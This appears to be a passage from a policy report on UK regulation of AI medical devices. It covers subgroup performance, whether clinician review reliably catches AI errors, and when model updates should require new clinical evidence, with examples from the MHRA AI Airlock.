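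When an approver can separate out the group where a model is weak, such as small hospitals, blocking use there makes more sense than blocking the whole product. Excluding patients from a service because of their skin tone is much harder to justify. DeepX Health, which makes a tool that sorts skin lesions by urgency, used the Airlock to explore whether monitoring could trigger retraining when the tool performs worse for one group. Participants asked how to check that retraining for one group hadn't harmed another, and whether foreign or artificial images could make up for the shortage of UK data. Those images could introduce their own distribution shift, so the final test would still need real UK patients with dark skin.

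### Whether human review counts as a safeguard

Developers often argue that a model's errors matter less because a clinician checks its output. If clinicians at the small hospitals in the hypothetical reviewed the system's readings instead of being replaced by it, they would have to catch more than 80 of the 180 findings it misses (about 44%) to do better than the 100 misses they make on their own. Catching half would leave 90 misses and make the system worthwhile, but catching 20% would leave 144.

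Approvers who assume that human review works are therefore assuming what they need to establish. The MHRA concluded that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, because people may check less carefully as they come to trust a system. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, so about 1% of what it produced was wrong, and doctors who rarely find errors have little reason to keep looking for them.

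The Airlock evidence for this decline is limited because it comes mainly from what workshop participants expected, not from measurements of how many errors clinicians caught over time. But relying on untested review is risky even if reviewers don't get worse. For example, when a Waymo car first sent a query about a school bus, the remote worker wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals.

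The arguments for giving review some credit are good reasons to require it, but they don't show how many errors it catches. Clinicians already check each other's work, they know things about the patient that the model doesn't, and a short trial can't reproduce trust that grows over a year. The Health Foundation's research also found that the public regards human oversight as essential.

A developer could measure this by giving clinicians old cases, including some that the system is known to get wrong, and counting the errors they correct. The cases should include unfamiliar inputs, since reviewers may find those harder too. Hospitals could repeat the exercise every few months. Airlock participants suggested also tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit. These signals are easier to collect but ambiguous, because a quick review with no edits could mean either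 that the clinician didn't look or that the draft was good.

Reduced review can also be deliberate. DeepX Health explored whether a change plan agreed in advance could let clinicians confirm fewer of its tool's outputs over time. Before allowing this, the approver should ask how many errors clinicians are catching, especially at sites where the tool does worse.

### When an update needs fresh evidence

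Requiring a new clinical study after every update would slow down useful repairs, but without any new studies, faults like the one in Waymo's school-bus software would get through. The MHRA used the Airlock to test whether the type of technical change could determine which updates need a new study, and concluded that it can't.

Lighter evidence seems reasonable for Panakeia's update to PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses slides of bowel tissue. The company improved its data checks and optimized the model, which raised performance without changing the product's purpose, claims or risk class. If the rules are unclear, a manufacturer might delay such an improvement by submitting it for full review, or wrongly treat a serious change as minor.

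DeepX Health's proposal to reduce clinician confirmation shows the opposite problem. The risk could rise even if the model stayed the same, because fewer people would catch its errors. A rule that covered only software changes would not apply to this case.

The NHS's Safe Summarisation tool, which drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital, has a more detailed plan for changes to its prompts, reference data, underlying model and monitoring. Swapping the underlying model can count as a major or minor change, depending on whether the new model belongs to the same family and reasons in a similar way. The tool's developers check each change against the measures they use in routine monitoring, such as the rate of invented content, and block it if it falls short. Participants agreed that another AI model's judgement of the summaries wasn't enough by itself.

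The Commission also liked the idea of linking updates to monitoring, which its members discussed in March 2026 (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026)). This only works if the monitoring measures something that matters to patients. Octopath's model detected about 91% of positive cases on average, but the rate varied from week to week, which its developer attributed to changes in the patients. A strict threshold could block a good update after one unusual week, while a loose one could miss a real decline.

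The "same family" rule for underlying models also gives less assurance than it seems to, because D'Amour and colleagues found that even a new random seed can matter. Every update therefore needs a paired test against the old version, with separate results for the sites and types of input where the system is weakest. This takes little work once someone has labelled the cases. An update should also require new evidence from patients and clinicians if the paired test shows a loss that could matter to patients, or if the update changes what the product is used for, who uses it or how much humans check its output.

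A product can change without its developer changing it. Airlock participants reported that models from outside suppliers can change in ways that are hard to trace to a single update. A developer that builds on such a model could ask the supplier to keep the tested version available, and regularly rerun the same cases to check whether the model has changed anyway.

Formal change plans may not cover the products with the least oversight. A draft UK regulation from 2026 would allow them only for products that an outside body has to approve. This would exclude Class I, the lowest-risk category, in which manufacturers register products on their own declaration. The Commission found that many AI products are in this category and that some may need more scrutiny. A hospital that wants evidence about an update to one of these products would have to require it in its contract.
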